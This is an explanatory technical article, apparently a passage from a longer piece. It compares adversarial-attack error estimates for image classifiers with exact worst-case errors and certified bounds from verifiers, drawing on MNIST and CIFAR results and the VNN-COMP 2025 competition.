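| Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The worst-case error is exact wherever the last two columns agree. The small convolutional network with certified training for an epsilon of 0.1 has a worst-case error of 4.38%. Its error under PGD is 4.11%, so PGD missed 27 images out of 10,000. The network gets 189 images wrong without an attack, and an attack can fool it on 249 of the other 9,811. The true fooling rate is therefore 2.54%, compared with 2.26% under PGD.

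PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images on the networks trained for larger epsilons. These figures also leave out the clean errors.

| Epsilon | Images that can be fooled | Images PGD fooled | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 43% |

Each row is a different network, trained for the epsilon in that row, so the trend does not show how a larger epsilon affects a fixed network. Tjeng and colleagues found a related pattern within each network. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded if the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached epsilon, probably because fewer starting points then lead to an error. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network whose nearest adversarial examples all lay just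 within epsilon of the original images would look robust under PGD without being so.

Part of the shortfall came from how PGD was run. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked the large convolutional network trained for an epsilon of 0.3 using PGD with five random starts, and measured an error of 21.04% instead of 19.70%. Where the loss was almost zero, they then aimed the attack at the second most likely label. They also replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve when computing gradients, because a perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off and make the original gradient misleading. With both changes, the measured error rose to 22.65%, and the attack missed 147 known errors instead of 442. On a small MNIST network trained for an epsilon of 0.4, the improved attack still fell 1.69 percentage points short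 of the exact error.

### What lies between an attack and a proof

Exact solving is often too slow, so many papers instead use a proof that takes less computation. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, enclose all permitted versions of an image in a simple geometric shape and compute a shape that contains every output the network could give for them. If the true label has the highest score everywhere in the output shape, the image is certified. The output shape usually contains outputs that no permitted image produces, so a failed proof does not mean an adversarial example exists. Mirman and colleagues train their networks to keep these shapes small.

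One of the MNIST networks has 89,606 weights and 3,604 ReLUs. Its accuracy is 96.9% on clean images and 93.6% under PGD at an epsilon of 0.3, and the proof certifies 89.1% of the images at that epsilon. Its worst-case error is therefore between 6.4% and 10.9%, and its true fooling rate is between 3.4% and 8.0%. The network classified about 450 images correctly under PGD that the method failed to certify. These results alone can't show whether PGD missed an adversarial example or the proof was too loose for any given one of those images.

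Tjeng and colleagues' exact results make it possible to separate the two causes of such a gap, missed adversarial examples and loose proofs. For the small convolutional network trained for 0.3, the best earlier proof bounded the error at 35.03%, 12.3 points above the error under PGD. The exact error is 25.79%, so missed adversarial examples account for 3.1 points of the gap and the loose proof for 9.2. Across the five networks with exact figures, loose proofs account for 58% to 89% of the gap. If the same held for Mirman and colleagues' network, most of the 450 images would be robust, but their training and proof methods are different, so the split could be too.

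A solver that runs out of time leaves a similar gap. The fully connected network with 500 units has the widest gap in the table, with a lower limit of 14.36% and an upper limit of 30.81%. Another verifier had certified 372 of the images that the solver could not settle, and counting those certificates reduces the upper limit to 27.09%. Tjeng and colleagues also set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and enlarged the rest to compensate. Clean error rose by only 0.04 percentage points, and the limits narrowed to 15.03% and 18.26%. These limits apply to the altered network, but they suggest that much of the original gap was due to the difficulty of the proof.

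A proof for one network and an attack on another can show which has the lower worst-case error, even when neither error is known exactly. At an epsilon of 0.3, Mirman and colleagues' network is provably robust on at least 89.1% of the MNIST test images. The MNIST challenge network is robust on at most 88.00%, because the best attack on its leaderboard fooled it on the other 12.00%. The first network therefore has higher true robust accuracy on these images. Accuracies under attack could not have shown this alone, because they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

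The ranges for two networks often overlap, in which case either could be the more robust. This is true of two other networks that Mirman and colleagues tested, one with 166,406 weights and one with 5.4 million. The larger network has higher accuracy under PGD (95.4% against 93.1%), but the smaller one has higher certified accuracy (89.3% against 88.8%).

### Are verifiable networks a fair sample?

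The five networks with exact errors are not typical small classifiers. Four had certified training, and the fifth, a fully connected network, had PGD training with an added penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Sparser networks are usually easier to verify. When few ReLUs can switch near an image, the network is also closer to linear there, which tends to make gradients more useful to an attacker. Attacks may therefore miss fewer errors on such networks than on ordinary ones, but PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images on the network trained for 0.4.

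The small convolutional network with PGD training allows a closer comparison because it has the same design as the certified one, and its training was closer to common practice. About 546 of its ReLUs could switch, compared with 121 in the certified network, and the solver needed 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. The solver left 300 images undecided, so the exact shortfall is unknown. PGD missed only 3% of the vulnerable images if all 300 are robust, but half if all 300 have adversarial examples.

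There is less direct evidence on networks with ordinary training. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances to the nearest adversarial example for 100 MNIST images, using networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. The best proof method that needed little compute certified less than half the true L-infinity distance. Such a method might therefore certify a network only up to 0.05 when it is robust up to 0.1. This result measures how loose the proofs are on ordinary networks, but not how many errors an attack misses.

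Other papers compare attacks with exact distances on a few images. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used ten MNIST images, with all nine wrong labels as targets for each, on one network with adversarial training and one without. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) used 50 images and two fully connected networks, the larger with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. Samples this small can show that an attack finds larger perturbations than necessary, but they give only a rough estimate of how far its fooling rate falls below the worst-case error at a fixed epsilon.

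*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares the distances found by a pool of attacks with those from Tjeng and colleagues' solver, across several network designs and training techniques. The two distances differed by less than 1/255 for 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 77.8% of the MNIST examples. The MNIST figure had a spread of 16 percentage points, so the attacks probably did much worse in some settings than in others.

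A small error in distance usually causes a small error in the fooling rate. If an attack overestimates an image's distance by less than 1/255, it can miss that image at a given epsilon only if the true distance is within 1/255 below that epsilon. On a curve as steep as the PyTorch tutorial network's between epsilon 0.15 and 0.2, about 1.8% of the test images would lie in such a band. The remaining 22% of MNIST examples, where the overestimate was larger, could add more misses.

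Lee and Chandrakasan also found that ordinary training, without any defence, can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and rescales the values after each convolution. At an epsilon of 4/255, their repairs to the attacks lowered its accuracy from 28.66% to 6.89% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.07% under PGD. The repaired PGD result puts the worst-case error between 99.93% and 100%, so a proof could add almost nothing. Proofs are more useful for ordinary networks at small epsilons, where the attack fails on many images.

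### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that try to prove properties of neural networks, is the easiest place to see the current state of verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe seven programs that ran on rented computers of equal cost. Each task has its own time limit, and the limits for one set of tasks can total at most six hours. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

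Alpha-beta-CROWN won, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the main track. It settled 2,575 tasks, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. Like Tjeng and colleagues' solver, it splits a problem into cases according to whether a ReLU is on or off. But it bounds each case mainly by passing linear upper and lower limits through the layers on a graphics processor, which is much faster than solving a linear program for every case. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer program.

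The competition's residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, have between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights. The time limit for each image was 100 seconds. The organisers of these tasks trained the networks with a simple linear bound, then removed the images that this bound could already certify. The training made the networks easier to verify, but the remaining images were harder than average. A secondary track included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel.

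One set of tasks includes ordinarily trained, fully connected networks for MNIST, with seven layers of 250 units each. The tasks have short time limits because verifying a single image can take days. In 2026, a verifier still could not certify many images for Le and Cao's small residual MNIST networks, even at an epsilon of 0.007. The number of weights alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed.

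A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Under the competition's strict rule for counterexamples, three programs gave a total of 62 incorrect or unsupported answers. One set of tasks tests for such mistakes by including counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, so any claimed proof points to a bug. Rounding can also make results depend on hardware, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. They want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

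### The limits of a certificate

A certificate at one epsilon also holds at every smaller epsilon, but it guarantees nothing at larger ones. On the small convolutional network trained for an epsilon of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of ReLUs that might switch between active and inactive rose sharply once epsilon passed 0.102. The proofs had been easy at smaller epsilons because fewer ReLUs might switch.

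A certificate for one norm usually gives weak protection in others. An L-infinity certificate at 0.1 guarantees robustness to L2 perturbations only up to 0.1, a tenth of the change needed to turn one black pixel white.

A certificate also applies to a single image, so the 4.38% error is exact for the 10,000 MNIST test images but only an estimate for new digits from the same source, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points. That is more than the 0.27 points that PGD missed on this network. For the network trained for 0.4, the interval is about ±1 point, much less than the 9.76 points that PGD missed.
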